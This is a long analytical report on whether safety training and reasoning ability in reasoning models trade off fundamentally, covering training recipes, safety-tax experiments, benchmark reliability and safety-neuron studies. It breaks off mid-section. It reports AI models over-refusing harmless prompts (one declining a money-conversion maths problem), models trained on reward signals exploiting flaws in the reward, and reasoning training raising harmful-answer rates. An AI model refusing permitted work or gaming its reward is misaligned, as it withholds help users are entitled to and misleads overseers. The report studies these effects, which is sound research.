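# Is the trade-off between safety and reasoning in reasoning models fundamental, or a product of training recipes?

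## What the trade-off is and what would make it fundamental

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its answer. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, and published the weights and an account of the training. Reasoning models do much better than ordinary chat models at mathematics, programming and science questions, yet *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu et al., 2025) reports no obvious difference in structure between the two. They differ in how they are trained. Developers usually train an existing network further, so the new problem-solving skills are stored in the same weights as everything the network learned before, including when to refuse.

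Researchers have measured two kinds of loss. Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through long problems, often makes the model more willing to answer harmful requests. Safety training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, often lowers accuracy on hard problems when it follows reasoning training. These losses might reflect a limit on any training method, or they might come from the data, objectives, weight updates and ordering that developers have used so far.

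### How developers train reasoning models

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce a fixed set of written responses. To teach refusal, a developer pairs harmful questions with refusals and adjusts the model's weights to make those refusals highly probable. Developers teach reasoning the same way, using worked solutions to mathematics problems. Researchers call this distillation when a stronger model wrote the solutions. DeepSeek used R1 to make several smaller reasoning models this way.

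Reinforcement learning needs no written solutions. The model writes its own attempts, a reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek's algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. In the version that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, the model writes a group of $G$ answers to one question (16 in DeepSeek's runs), answer $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm computes an advantage for it:

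$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update moves the model toward the correct answers and away from the rest (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, their rewards are identical and the question gives no signal. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero, the first model in the series, for correct final answers and proper formatting, and the reward did not take harm into account.

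GRPO is on-policy, meaning it trains on responses sampled from the current model. SFT on a stored dataset is off-policy, because those responses did not come from the current model. But SFT can also be on-policy, for example when a developer samples ten answers from the current model, keeps the best one and fine-tunes on it.

The GRPO objective also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution over responses lies from another:

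$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Suppose the reference model refuses a harmful question 90% of the time, and "refuse" and "comply" are the only two responses. A trained model that refuses 89% of the time diverges from the reference by about 0.0005, while one that refuses 50% of the time diverges by about 0.51. Penalizing this divergence could in principle protect refusals during reasoning training, but only if the reference model refuses, the penalty has some weight and the training prompts include harmful questions. DeepSeek gave the penalty a coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty kept R1-Zero close to recent versions of itself rather than to the model it started from.

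LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and learns a small low-rank change to them. For example, a square weight matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-8 LoRA update to it is the product of two thin matrices with 65,536 entries in total, about 0.4% as many.

DeepSeek combined most of these tools in R1. It first ran SFT on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, then SFT again on a mixture of reasoning and other data. A second round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The harmlessness reward came from a model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of this round's 1,700 steps, because it found that training on them for longer could lead the model to exploit flaws in the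 reward.

Reasoning training therefore comes first and safety training second, though DeepSeek kept rewarding correct answers during the safety stage. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025), which introduced the term "safety tax" in this setting, simplified the sequence to two separate stages, and much of the later work does the same.

### Losses in both directions

Reasoning training can weaken refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In its main experiments, *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) fine-tunes Qwen2.5-Instruct chat models, which had already gone through safety training, on 10,000 reasoning examples. A keyword search flagged 146 of the examples, nearly all because the word "ricin" came up in a chemistry or science problem.

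Some of this safety loss has little to do with reasoning. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instruction data also weakened a model's refusals. Showing that reasoning training causes the loss therefore requires a comparison with other fine-tuning of similar size.

How developers induce reasoning also seems to matter. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) sorts reasoning models into three groups (SFT on reasoning traces, GRPO-style reinforcement learning, and distillation) and compares each with matching chat models. SFT preserved the chat models' behavior least. The SFT models produced more toxic output and, on short ethics questions, refused far more harmless prompts. This is hard to explain as a simple trade-off between safety and usefulness, since the models got worse at both. The comparison averages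 over different models within each group, so the differences can't be attributed to the training recipe alone.

When safety training follows reasoning training, reasoning gets worse. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune four reasoning models on SafeChain, a dataset of safe responses with long chains of thought. Accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks fell by about 20%, although the training mixture included reasoning problems meant to prevent that. In most cases, the models still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of harmful prompts.

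### The alignment tax before reasoning models

The idea of an alignment tax is older than reasoning models. The EA Forum's entry on the term, which gives "safety tax" as a synonym, cites a 2017 piece by Eliezer Yudkowsky on development time and a 2020 talk by Paul Christiano. There, the tax means any additional cost of making an AI system aligned. This report uses "alignment tax" more narrowly, to mean capability lost because a model was aligned, and "safety tax" for the case where safety training lowers a reasoning model's accuracy.

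Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, measured the alignment tax directly. They placed fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant before a language model's input and compared test scores with and without them. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, adding the conversations slightly lowered accuracy for models of all sizes.

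In March 2022 OpenAI reported on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model of human preferences. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that this training lowered scores on reading comprehension (the SQuAD and DROP benchmarks), commonsense sentence completion (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. They had put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, so learning to refuse did not cause the drop.

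Mixing in updates on the original pretraining text reduced the performance losses on every dataset and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, though scores on DROP, SQuAD and translation still lagged somewhat behind GPT-3's. Raising the KL penalty worked much worse. It cut the reward substantially and never fully restored performance on DROP or SQuAD.

Some early work reported a negative tax for larger models. Askell and colleagues' 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models wrote better code with the prompt than without it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that RLHF lowered small models' scores on standard language tests but raised the scores of models of those same two sizes.

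In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, one of the leads of the InstructGPT team, then divided the tax into lost performance, development cost, and delay before deployment. Leike proposed measuring lost performance by the extra computation a model needs at answering time to recover it. If the aligned model matches the old one only when it writes two answers and keeps the better, the tax is 100%. This measure matters more for reasoning models than it did for InstructGPT, because a reasoning model can often recover accuracy by writing a longer chain of thought. A safety method could therefore leave benchmark scores unchanged but make every answer require more computation.

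Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, treated the alignment tax as forgetting. They tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, and tracked its abilities as the reward rose. Translation and reading comprehension fell steadily, while commonsense question answering improved at first and then declined. The methods they tried for limiting the damage, including early stopping, LoRA and penalties on weight changes, all preserved some ability but gave up some reward. Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF worked best overall. It gave a better Pareto frontier between reward and retained ability (the set of outcomes at which one can be improved only by giving up some of the other) than nearly every other method. Replaying pretraining data, which had worked fairly well for InstructGPT, did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks.

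### Three claims and what would count against each

In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) asked whether trade-offs between safety and performance are fundamental or whether better methods could remove them, and found the evidence mixed. They avoided the phrase "alignment tax", partly because it suggests that accepting a loss in performance guarantees alignment.

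Definitions of the safety tax differ in how much they assume. Wang and colleagues define it as the phenomenon that fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance", which answers the question before anyone runs an experiment. *SAVeR²* (2026) only makes a comparison. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the reasoning model before safety training, $\theta$ the weights afterwards, and $\mathcal{J}_r$ the reasoning performance. The change is

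$$\Delta_r = \mathcal{J}_r(\theta) - \mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0)$$

and a tax exists only if $\Delta_r$ is negative. Whether it is negative for one training run, for every run from that starting point, or for every possible network are separate matters, and writers on the subject often run them together.

The broadest claim is that limited capacity prevents any network of a given size from being fully good at both reasoning and safety. A single network that reasons as well as the best reasoner of its size and is as safe as the safest would count against this claim, whether its developers mixed safety data into every stage of training or started again from pretraining. Nobody knows the true ceiling on either skill, so in practice the comparison is with the best existing models, and a defender of the claim can always reply that a model trained only for reasoning would have scored higher still.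 A shortage of capacity should also ease as networks grow, and Bai and colleagues warned that alignment work on small models alone could mislead if people extrapolate it to large ones.

A narrower claim is that any further training to make a finished reasoning model safe must reduce its reasoning ability. A single run that starts from such a model, reaches the required level of safety and leaves reasoning intact would refute this claim. A network trained on both skills from the start would not, because its training didn't start from a finished reasoning model. The claim differs meaningfully from the first one only if the further training is limited. With unlimited data and computation, a developer could in principle retrain the network into almost anything, so the useful version concerns small updates, such as a short fine-tuning run or one that stays within a set KL divergence. Some geometric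 definitions of the tax try to make this version precise by using the overlap between the directions of change for safety and for reasoning.

The weakest claim is that current recipes happen to reduce reasoning ability somewhat. It would count against this claim if researchers repeated the runs with the usual recipes, checked the scoring, and found no loss. The 20% drop with SafeChain supports this claim but, on its own, neither of the others. Huang and colleagues wrote of a seemingly "unavoidable trade-off" but tied it to the sequential pipeline they had tested, so their result supports only this weakest claim.

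The same distinction applies to the reverse loss, where reasoning training makes a model less safe. A training run that added reasoning ability to a safe chat model without raising its rate of harmful answers would be a counterexample to the narrower claim about this loss.

A measure of safety has to count over-refusal, or declining harmless requests, as a failure, because a model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer. On harmful tasks, safety and capability conflict whatever the training method. Anwar and colleagues point out that a model skilled enough at biology research might help someone make a biological weapon. A model that refuses to help with this fails the task by definition. The dispute over reasoning models is about harmless problems, such as competition mathematics, where a safe model has no reason to do worse.

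### Why one success counts for more than many failures

The capacity claim and the claim about finished models both imply that every method of making a model safer weakens its reasoning, so one method that doesn't is enough to refute them. A long list of methods that do weaken reasoning does not prove them, because the list covers only what people have tried, and those methods tend to be similar. If twenty papers all test SFT on stored refusals after reasoning training, their results are closer to one test repeated twenty times.

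A measured frontier shows the best trade-off among the methods tested, and the true frontier may lie well beyond it. In InstructGPT, varying only the KL penalty would have shown a persistent trade-off between reward and reading comprehension, but mixing in pretraining text removed most of it. The frontier that Lin and colleagues measured also moved outward when they added weight averaging. A model inside the true frontier can still improve at both safety and reasoning, so even if a fundamental trade-off exists at the extreme, it need not explain the losses seen today. Proving that the trade-off is fundamental takes an argument that covers methods nobody has tried yet, which in practice means a mathematical proof whose assumptions hold for real networks.

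A claimed counterexample also needs checking. Many of these studies use AIME 2024, a competition test with only 30 problems. At 40% accuracy, with one answer per problem, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so "no loss on AIME" is compatible with a real loss of several points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard error at 90% accuracy is about 1.3 points.

The baseline can also hide a loss in reasoning ability. If the safety stage includes extra reasoning training, as DeepSeek's did, the final model may match or beat the earlier one and so show no tax under the *SAVeR²* definition. It may still reason worse than it would have after the same reasoning training without the safety data. Detecting that loss requires a control run on the reasoning data alone.

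## The cost measured when safety training follows reasoning training

In March 2025, Huang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 safety examples. They went through the examples five times, updating all the weights at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight H200 GPUs.

Huang and colleagues ran this safety training once with each of two datasets. They built the first, DirectRefusal, from harmful questions in the BeaverTails collection, and gave every question the same one-sentence chain of thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built the second, SafeChain, for their paper of the same name. They had the reasoning model R1-70B answer 50,000 prompts five times each and kept the roughly 40,000 prompts for which a classifier judged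 all five answers safe. For each, they stored one answer with its long chain of thought. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 of the SafeChain examples, all with plainly worded harmful prompts. Neither of their training sets contained a harmless request.

They measured accuracy on AIME 2024, MATH500 and GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. To measure safety, they gave the model 1,000 BeaverTails prompts that it had not seen in training and used BeaverTails' own classifier to count the harmful answers. The first row below is Qwen-32B-Instruct, the chat model from which s1.1-32B was built. All figures are percentages.

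| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training raised the chat model's average accuracy by 22.6 points, and DirectRefusal then lowered it by 30.9. The final model did worse on all three tests than the chat model had before reasoning training. On MATH500, it solved 244 problems, while the chat model had solved 326.

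SafeChain preserved about two-thirds of the gain from reasoning training. It also halved the rate of harmful answers, but the new rate was still nearly twice the chat model's, so SafeChain restored only part of the safety that reasoning training had removed.

### The cost does not always buy safety

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more reasoning models, DeepSeek's distilled 32B model and LIMO-32B, using only GPQA for accuracy.

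| | s1.1-32B | DeepSeek-32B | LIMO-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA before safety training | 58.59 | 55.56 | 49.49 |
| GPQA after DirectRefusal | 35.35 | 40.40 | 34.85 |
| GPQA after SafeChain | 51.52 | 54.55 | 41.41 |
| Harmful answers before | 60.4 | 50.7 | 29.5 |
| Harmful answers after DirectRefusal | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.2 |
| Harmful answers after SafeChain | 30.8 | 42.1 | 30.5 |

After SafeChain training, LIMO-32B answered 16 fewer GPQA questions correctly and was no safer, since the one-point rise in harmful answers is within sampling error. Wang and colleagues summarized the experiment as showing that greater safety came with larger losses in general ability, but this run doesn't fit that pattern. A model that loses accuracy and gains no safety is well inside the Pareto frontier, so its loss is weak evidence of where the frontier is.

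DeepSeek-32B answered only two fewer questions correctly after training on SafeChain, perhaps because another DeepSeek model had written the data. But its rate of harmful answers fell by only 8.6 percentage points, and Huang and colleagues took this smaller safety gain as a sign that the trade-off still held.

Huang and colleagues also said their results contradicted those of Jiang and colleagues, who had trained two smaller DeepSeek models on the full SafeChain dataset and found little or no loss. R1-7B went from 83.4% to 83.6% on MATH500, and R1-8B from 86.6% to 83.2%. The two papers partly agree, because Huang and colleagues also found almost no loss on the one DeepSeek model they tested, and the safety gain was modest in both. In Jiang and colleagues' study, R1-7B's share of safe answers on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, rose only from 36.4% to 53.4%. When they trained the model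 on answers from GPT-3.5 instead, that share rose to 95.2%, but accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.3% to 14.5%.

Later reruns mostly confirm that DirectRefusal lowers reasoning accuracy, though the size of the drop varies. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) applied it to R1-7B in *SAFEPATH*, and accuracy fell from 94.8% to 85.0% on MATH500 and from 54.6% to 38.9% on GPQA, but did not fall on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The rate of harmful answers on BeaverTails fell only from 41.4% to 32.1%, far less than in the original experiment.

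In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) again applied safety training to s1.1-32B, with the same learning rate and number of epochs as the original study. The original study's first author also worked on this one, so it is not a fully independent check. GPQA accuracy fell from 60.1% to 35.4%, almost exactly as before. MATH500 accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.4%, a loss of 18 points, compared with 43 in the original experiment.

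Some of the variation between papers may come from the data, because papers sometimes use the same name for different datasets. *ThinkSafe* (2026) lists a "DirectRefusal" baseline with prompts from WildJailbreak instead of BeaverTails, and a "SafeChain" baseline with 40,000 examples instead of 1,000.

### The loss of safety during reasoning training

The first two rows of the s1.1-32B table show that reasoning training also reduced safety, raising the rate of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. LIMO-32B started from the same chat model and also learned from a small set of worked solutions, but its rate rose only to 29.5%. The size of the increase evidently depends a lot on the training data or procedure.

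Huang and colleagues suggested, based on three models, that harmfulness rises in proportion to reasoning accuracy, but one of their comparisons is doubtful. They treated Qwen-32B-Instruct as the parent of DeepSeek-32B, while Jiang and colleagues list the parent as Qwen2.5-32B, the pretrained model without the chat and safety training. If Jiang and colleagues are right, DeepSeek-32B had no trained refusals to lose, and the 34-point gap between it and Qwen-32B-Instruct doesn't measure the effect of reasoning training.

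Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMLRM*, looked for the same loss in models that take images as well as text, and called it the "reasoning tax". They compared five multimodal reasoning models with their four parent models, and had GPT-4o-mini rate each response from 0 (harmless) to 5. They counted an attack as successful if the response scored 4 or 5. The success rate averaged 59.52% for the reasoning models and 28.22% for the parent models, a gap of 31.3 points (the abstract gives 37.44%). The gap was still 25.9 points when they counted only the final answers and not the visible reasoning, so most of the loss was in the answers.

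One of the five models, Mulberry-LLaMA, became slightly safer, and Fang and colleagues thought it might offer a blueprint for safer designs. Their detailed ratings show the improvement on plain harmful requests. But when the requests came with images designed to get around refusals, the model did worse on one of the two benchmarks, where its average rating rose from about 2.5 to 3.4.

Reinforcement learning may damage safety less than SFT does. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards improved reasoning and left safety intact on five adversarial benchmarks. But reinforcement learning does not guarantee that safety is preserved. MM-Eureka, a multimodal model that Fang and colleagues tested, was trained to reason with rule-based reinforcement learning, and its average harm rating on plain requests was about 3.2, compared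 with 1.5 for its parent model.

### What the accuracy scores measure

Each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 is worth 3.3 points on that test. In an unweighted average of three tests, one AIME problem counts as much as almost 17 MATH500 problems. After training on SafeChain, s1.1-32B lost 7.1 points on average, and three AIME problems account for 3.3 of them. On GPQA, the standard error of a difference between two models is about 5 points if their errors are independent. LIMO-32B's loss of 8 points is therefore suggestive on its own, and DeepSeek-32B's loss of 1 point could easily be noise. The losses from DirectRefusal are much too large to be noise.

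The definition of the tax can add to the problem. *SAVeR²* sets the tax equal to the drop in performance and counts any gain as zero:

$$\text{tax} = \max(\mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0) - \mathcal{J}_r(\theta),\ 0)$$

Counting losses but not gains is harmless if performance is known exactly. On a small test, though, it makes random variation look like a tax. A model that truly solves 40% of AIME problems both before and after safety training would show an average tax of about 5 points if it answered each problem once.

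Different laboratories also get very different scores for the same model. Jiang and colleagues measured R1-8B at 16.7% on AIME 2024 before training on SafeChain and 43.3% after, a gain of eight problems. Jeung and colleagues measured it at 53.3% before and 36.7% after, a loss of five. Safety data is unlikely to have taught the model to solve eight more competition problems. Jiang and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, and this probably lowered their starting score. They noted that greedy decoding makes the R1 models prone to repeating themselves, but corrected for it only on the programming tests.

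A limit on response length can also make the loss in reasoning from safety training look smaller than it is. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for the chain of thought and answer together, and under that limit s1.1-32B solved 8 AIME problems before safety training, compared with 12 in the original experiment. A tight limit mostly lowers the scores of models that think for a long time, so if safety training shortens a model's thinking, the limit lowers the score before training more than the score after it.

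### What the safety scores measure

The safety scores are also inconsistent. On BeaverTails, DeepSeek-32B gave harmful answers 50.7% of the time in tests by Huang and colleagues, and 32.0% in tests by Jeung and colleagues. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on R1-ACT, a dataset that teaches a model to assess whether a request is harmful before answering it. The trained model scored 98.4% for safety across three benchmarks, judged mainly by Llama Guard, but gave harmful answers to 40% of BeaverTails prompts, where a different judge was used. Judges also make mistakes. Jiang and colleagues checked four judges against human labels on 272 responses from reasoning models, and accuracy ranged from 70% for matching refusal phrases to 88% for Llama Guard.

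Fine-tuning can make these errors worse. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small chat models on harmless tasks and tracked accuracy, coherence and safety together. After training on multiple-choice science questions, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters had mostly lost the ability to write a sensible reply and often answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard marked many of these replies unsafe, and the model's measured harmfulness rose from 27% to 49%. The choice of benchmark could also reverse a conclusion, as when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on school mathematics became safer on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another.

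Lost ability can also produce the opposite error, where a model tries to give a harmful answer and fails. Huang and colleagues, for example, asked for a Spanish swear word beginning with "f". The original s1.1-32B found one after a long search. The SafeChain version didn't refuse either, but it listed other swear words and wrongly concluded that none began with "f". The classifier still flagged this answer as offensive, but a judge might reasonably rate a failed attempt to answer a more dangerous question as less harmful.

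None of the harmful-answer rates count over-refusal, so a rate near zero overstates what DirectRefusal achieved. Before safety training, s1.1-7B refused none of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of innocent questions that resemble harmful ones. After Xie and colleagues trained it on DirectRefusal, it refused about half of them. When they trained it on STAR-1 instead, another safety dataset, it also refused about half, and with R1-ACT it refused about a fifth. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) also raises concerns about over-refusal in two safety-trained versions of R1-7B.

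### Lost ability or a habit of thinking briefly

A model can score lower because it can no longer solve a problem, or because it now stops working on it too soon. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) traces this distinction to psychology, where researchers separate what a person has stored in memory from what they can currently retrieve. It also describes earlier work in which language models recovered apparently lost skills after a change of prompt or a few old training examples.

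DirectRefusal is a plausible cause of the second kind of loss, because each of its examples contains only one sentence of thought. Skipping the chain of thought lowers accuracy even when the weights stay the same. When Jeung and colleagues forced DeepSeek-32B to start with an empty chain of thought, its GPQA accuracy fell from 66.2% to 53.0% and its AIME accuracy from 63.3% to 30.0%, while its average rate of harmful answers fell from 25.9% to 3.0%. This looks like a safety tax, but the model kept its reasoning ability, and removing the restriction would restore its accuracy. The 13-point drop on GPQA is close to the 15 points the same model lost after DirectRefusal training in the original experiment, though the test setups differed.

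Jeung and colleagues also found that models trained on DirectRefusal spent much less time on reasoning benchmarks. In another experiment, they trained R1-8B to begin its thoughts about harmful prompts with a sentence calling them harmful. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 90.4% to 47.6%. On one problem about converting money, it used that sentence and declined to help. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from over-refusals counted as wrong answers.

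*ThinkSafe* provides a more controlled comparison. The model generated its own training data, which combined refusals of harmful prompts with fully reasoned answers to harmless ones. Removing the reasoning from only the refusals lowered Qwen3-4B's average accuracy from 77.2% to 57.8% and made harmful answers more common, even though the answers to harmless prompts still included their reasoning.

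The most detailed evidence on recovery comes from a study without any safety training. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) trained copies of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on the model's own correct mathematics solutions. One copy was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each. Both then solved about 95% of held-out problems. The study next trained both copies for 20 updates, at a high learning rate, on short puzzles with bare answers. The copy trained once on each solution still solved 94.8% of the mathematics problems, but the copy trained on repeated solutions solved only 22.5%. The median response was 1,294 tokens long for the first of these and 103 for the second.

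Telling the damaged model to continue whenever it stopped early recovered only 6.5% of the gap between the two copies. Further training closed almost the whole gap, with either five updates on a total of 160 new mathematics solutions or 20 updates on chat responses that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics. The chat result is strong evidence that the model had kept its mathematical ability but stopped using it properly.

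Sheikh used LoRA, and recovery may be harder after the full fine-tuning that Huang and colleagues used, but Sheikh's result may still help explain their experiment. The recipes behind s1.1-32B and LIMO-32B repeat a small set of solutions, five times for s1 and fifteen for LIMO, while DeepSeek trained its distilled models on a far larger set. After SafeChain training, s1.1-32B and LIMO-32B lost 7 and 8 points on GPQA and DeepSeek-32B lost 1, as one would expect if repetition had left the first two models' reasoning fragile. The DirectRefusal results fit this explanation less well, because LIMO-32B lost 14.6 points and DeepSeek-32B lost 15.2, even though LIMO's recipe used the most repetition.

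Huang and colleagues did not report response lengths on the reasoning tests or try to restore the lost accuracy, so their experiment can't show whether the model lost the ability to reason or just the habit of using it. A short round of reasoning training after DirectRefusal would help distinguish the two. Because the original reasoning training had weakened the model's refusals, the test would also need to check whether the harmful answers came back.

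## The argument that safety and reasoning share neurons and directions

If a language model uses the same internal parts for refusal and reasoning, training that changes those parts to improve one could easily disrupt the other. This would explain why reasoning training weakens refusals and why safety training lowers accuracy.

Researchers have looked for neurons and directions that safety and reasoning share. A neuron is a single unit inside a layer, and its activation is the number it outputs at a given point in the text. A direction is a weighted combination of many neurons' activations.

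An early version of the argument concerned helpfulness. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared three 7-billion-parameter models before and after safety training and ranked their neurons by how much the activations had changed. Copying the activations of the top 20,000 neurons (3% to 6% of the total) from the safety-trained model into its earlier version reproduced over 90% of the trained model's safety, while copying those of random neurons had no effect.

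Chen and colleagues then trained other copies to be more helpful, and many of the same neurons changed. Copying the helpfulness-trained model's activations into about 15,000 of these shared neurons made the safety-trained model more helpful and less safe. Copying in the other direction made the helpfulness-trained model safer and less helpful. The researchers took this to explain the alignment tax, but only for the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. The neurons that changed when they trained a model on reasoning preferences had much less in common with the safety neurons. That work predates reasoning models, though, and training on long chains of thought may affect more of the network.

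### Switching off safety neurons

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, applied the argument to reasoning itself. To find the neurons that matter for refusal, they took the 300 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark and wrote a second version of each, adding a sentence stating a malicious purpose, such as laundering money. Models refuse these versions more often; Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers fell from 22.94% to 5%.

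For each pair of requests, they recorded every neuron's highest activation across the request and the model's response, and listed the neurons whose activation was most raised in the second version. They called the neurons that made the list for every pair "safety-critical". They then set these neurons to zero while the models answered questions, and as a control did the same to an equal number of random neurons. The average changes, in percentage points, were:

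| | Safety-critical neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | +13.26 | −2.19 |
| Math accuracy | −18.19 | −7.32 |

The control matters because switching off any large group of neurons does some damage. Switching off random neurons lowered math accuracy by about 7 points, compared with 18 for the safety-critical neurons, so roughly 11 points of the loss are specific to the safety-critical ones.

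Even 11 points may be too high. The method selects neurons with large differences in activation, which are probably more active in general than randomly chosen neurons, so losing them should hurt performance more on almost any task. A control group matched for typical activation would have been fairer. The two versions of each request also differ in wording, not just in whether the model refuses, so some of the selected neurons may respond to any mention of crime.

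Setting neurons to zero is also much cruder than training. The experiment suggests that math ability and refusal depend on some of the same neurons. It doesn't show that training a model to be better at math has to change those neurons in a way that weakens refusal.

### Activation shifts during training

To connect the shared neurons to training, Yan and colleagues defined a measure called Reciprocal Activation Shift (RAS). Let $a_j$ and $a'_j$ be the activation of neuron $j$ on harmful requests before and after reasoning training, and let $b_j$ and $b'_j$ be the same for math problems. One quantity measures how much activations shrink on harmful requests, and the other how much they grow on math:

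$$\delta^- = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j:\,a_j>a'_j}\left|\frac{a_j-a'_j}{a'_j}\,a_j\right| \qquad \delta^+ = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j:\,b'_j>b_j}\left|\frac{b'_j-b_j}{b_j}\,b'_j\right|$$

RAS is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\text{RAS} = \frac{2\,\delta^-\delta^+}{\delta^-+\delta^+}$$

RAS is a harmonic mean, so it is high only if both shifts are high. Shifts of 0.4 and 0.4 give a RAS of 0.4, while shifts of 0.7 and 0.1, which have the same ordinary average, give 0.175. A high RAS is meant to indicate that neurons are moving from refusal to math. But the formula is sensitive to activations near zero. A neuron that falls from 1 to 0.5 adds 1 to the first sum, while a neuron that falls from 1 to 0.01 adds 99.

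Yan and colleagues fine-tuned four models on GSM8k, a set of grade-school math problems, and saved eight checkpoints during training. They then correlated RAS and several alternatives with the change in the rate of harmful answers:

| | OLMo2-1B | Qwen3-4B | Phi3.5-Mini | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAS, safety-critical neurons | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| RAS, random neurons | 0.68 | −0.67 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
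| KL divergence from the original model | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.13 | −0.80 | 0.23 |
| Growth on math only ($\delta^+$) | 0.78 | 0.76 | −0.18 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Shrinkage on harmful requests only ($\delta^-$) | 0.48 | −0.46 | 0.61 | −0.31 | 0.08 |

RAS has the best average, but the evidence is weak. With eight checkpoints, a correlation has to be about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the Qwen result clearly meets that threshold. Checkpoints from one training run also aren't independent, and any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate. KL divergence did better than RAS on OLMo2-1B, and its low average comes mostly from Mistral. Without Mistral, the averages are 0.63 for RAS and 0.57 for KL divergence.

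The last two rows are a bigger problem for the argument. If models become less safe because reasoning training takes neurons away from refusal, the shrinkage on harmful requests should predict the loss of safety, but on average it barely does. Most of RAS's predictive power comes from growth on math. When Yan and colleagues repeated the analysis with models trained on logic puzzles, growth alone averaged 0.56 and RAS 0.58. RAS may therefore mostly track how far the reasoning training has progressed. It was also higher after training on solutions edited to cut corners than on cleaned-up ones, so the amount of interference seems to depend on the data.

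### A safety direction and a reasoning direction

Two behaviors can use the same neurons in different combinations, and training could then in principle change one combination without changing the other. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues looked for such combinations in the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat models. After reasoning training, the rate of harmful answers on HEx-PHI rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for the smaller model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the larger one.

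They extracted the safety direction from the chat model before reasoning training. They took 520 harmful prompts and paired each with two replies, a fixed refusal and the beginning of a compliant answer. They ran both versions through the model and recorded the hidden state $h$, the list of numbers that a layer passes on (2,048 of them in the 3B model), at the last token. The safety direction at that layer is the average difference, scaled to length 1:

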